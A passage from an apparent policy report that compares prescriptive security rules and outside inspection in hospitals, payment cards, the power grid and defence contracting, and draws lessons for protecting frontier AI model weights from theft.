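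Opponents of prescriptive rules can fairly cite this result, but it does not show that mandates are useless. Suppose a measure cuts the yearly risk of a breach by 30 per cent at a hospital that chose it and by 15 per cent at a hospital that bought it under pressure. The second hospital is still safer than if it had bought nothing. Hospitals that adopt measures voluntarily may also have better managers, who would have prevented some breaches anyway. Regulatory pressure is also not the same as a prescriptive rule, and the main federal security regulation for health data left many decisions to each hospital.

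Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) reached a related result in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, a study of more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The technology worked better at hospitals that appeared to have made it part of how they operated than at those that seemed to have adopted it for show. The researchers inferred how each hospital had adopted the technology from characteristics such as its size, age and ownership, and did not observe this directly.

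A newer experiment tested security training, a measure that regulators like to require. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns, emails designed to trick people into clicking a harmful link, to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation over eight months. Staff who received training after falling for an email failed only 1.7 per cent less often than untrained staff. Having recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference. The specific safeguards in the FTC's newer orders include yearly training, which is easy for an inspector to verify but did very little against phishing at this organisation.

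### How closely these fields resemble weight security

| Field | Organisations covered | Main attackers | Does a theft come to light? | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards | Millions | Criminals | Usually, through fraud | Largely, by replacing cards and refunding charges |
| Power grid | More than 1,000 | States | A blackout would, but a quiet intrusion may not | Mostly, by restoring power |
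| Defence contractors | More than 200,000 | States | Often not | No |
| Model weights | About a dozen | States, criminals, rivals and insiders | Possibly never | No |

Payment card data is the weakest comparison for model weights, although it has the most figures available. Wyndham learned of its second and third breaches because cardholders complained about fraudulent charges. The theft of a model may prompt no such complaints, so a regime that depends on learning from failures would work much better for cards than for weights.

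Defence contracting is the closest match to frontier AI in its attackers, its need for secrecy and the permanence of a leak, but it involves far more companies. The Pentagon has to rely on private assessors because it cannot visit tens of thousands of contractors. A government could visit a dozen AI developers, which supports the Institute for Security and Technology's suggestion of government-run assessments. Leaks from the hospitals Kwon and Johnson studied are also permanent, since nobody can make a medical record secret again, but most hospitals are not defending themselves against a large intelligence operation.

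### Wording and inspection

Most of these rule-based regimes combine detailed wording with outside inspection, so a good or bad record could be due to either. MORSECORP's scores come closest to showing the effect of inspection alone. The company and the consultant applied the same 110 requirements, and their scores differed by 246 points on a scale that spans 313. Prosecutors chose that case because it was bad, and some of the company's systems may have changed in the 18 months between the scores, so a typical gap is surely smaller. But precise wording did not make the company's own assessment reliable.

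The grid rules come closer to isolating the effect of wording, because auditors enforced both versions. The first version required utilities to judge which of their assets were critical, which let companies exclude themselves before an auditor had anything to inspect. The later version gave them thresholds. The FTC's order against LabMD, by contrast, combined open wording with outside assessments every two years. An assessor might well have found real weaknesses, but under Tjoflat's reasoning the FTC could not have punished LabMD for failing to fix them.

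In these cases, inspection was the better way to find out how secure a company was, while specific wording established who was covered and gave the regulator something to enforce. Verizon's figures suggest that companies subject to both can still fall short between inspections. For weights, this favours measures that work without anyone having to remember them, such as the cables RAND suggests, which physically cannot carry data out quickly, over measures that mostly produce proof of compliance, such as a certificate from an annual course.
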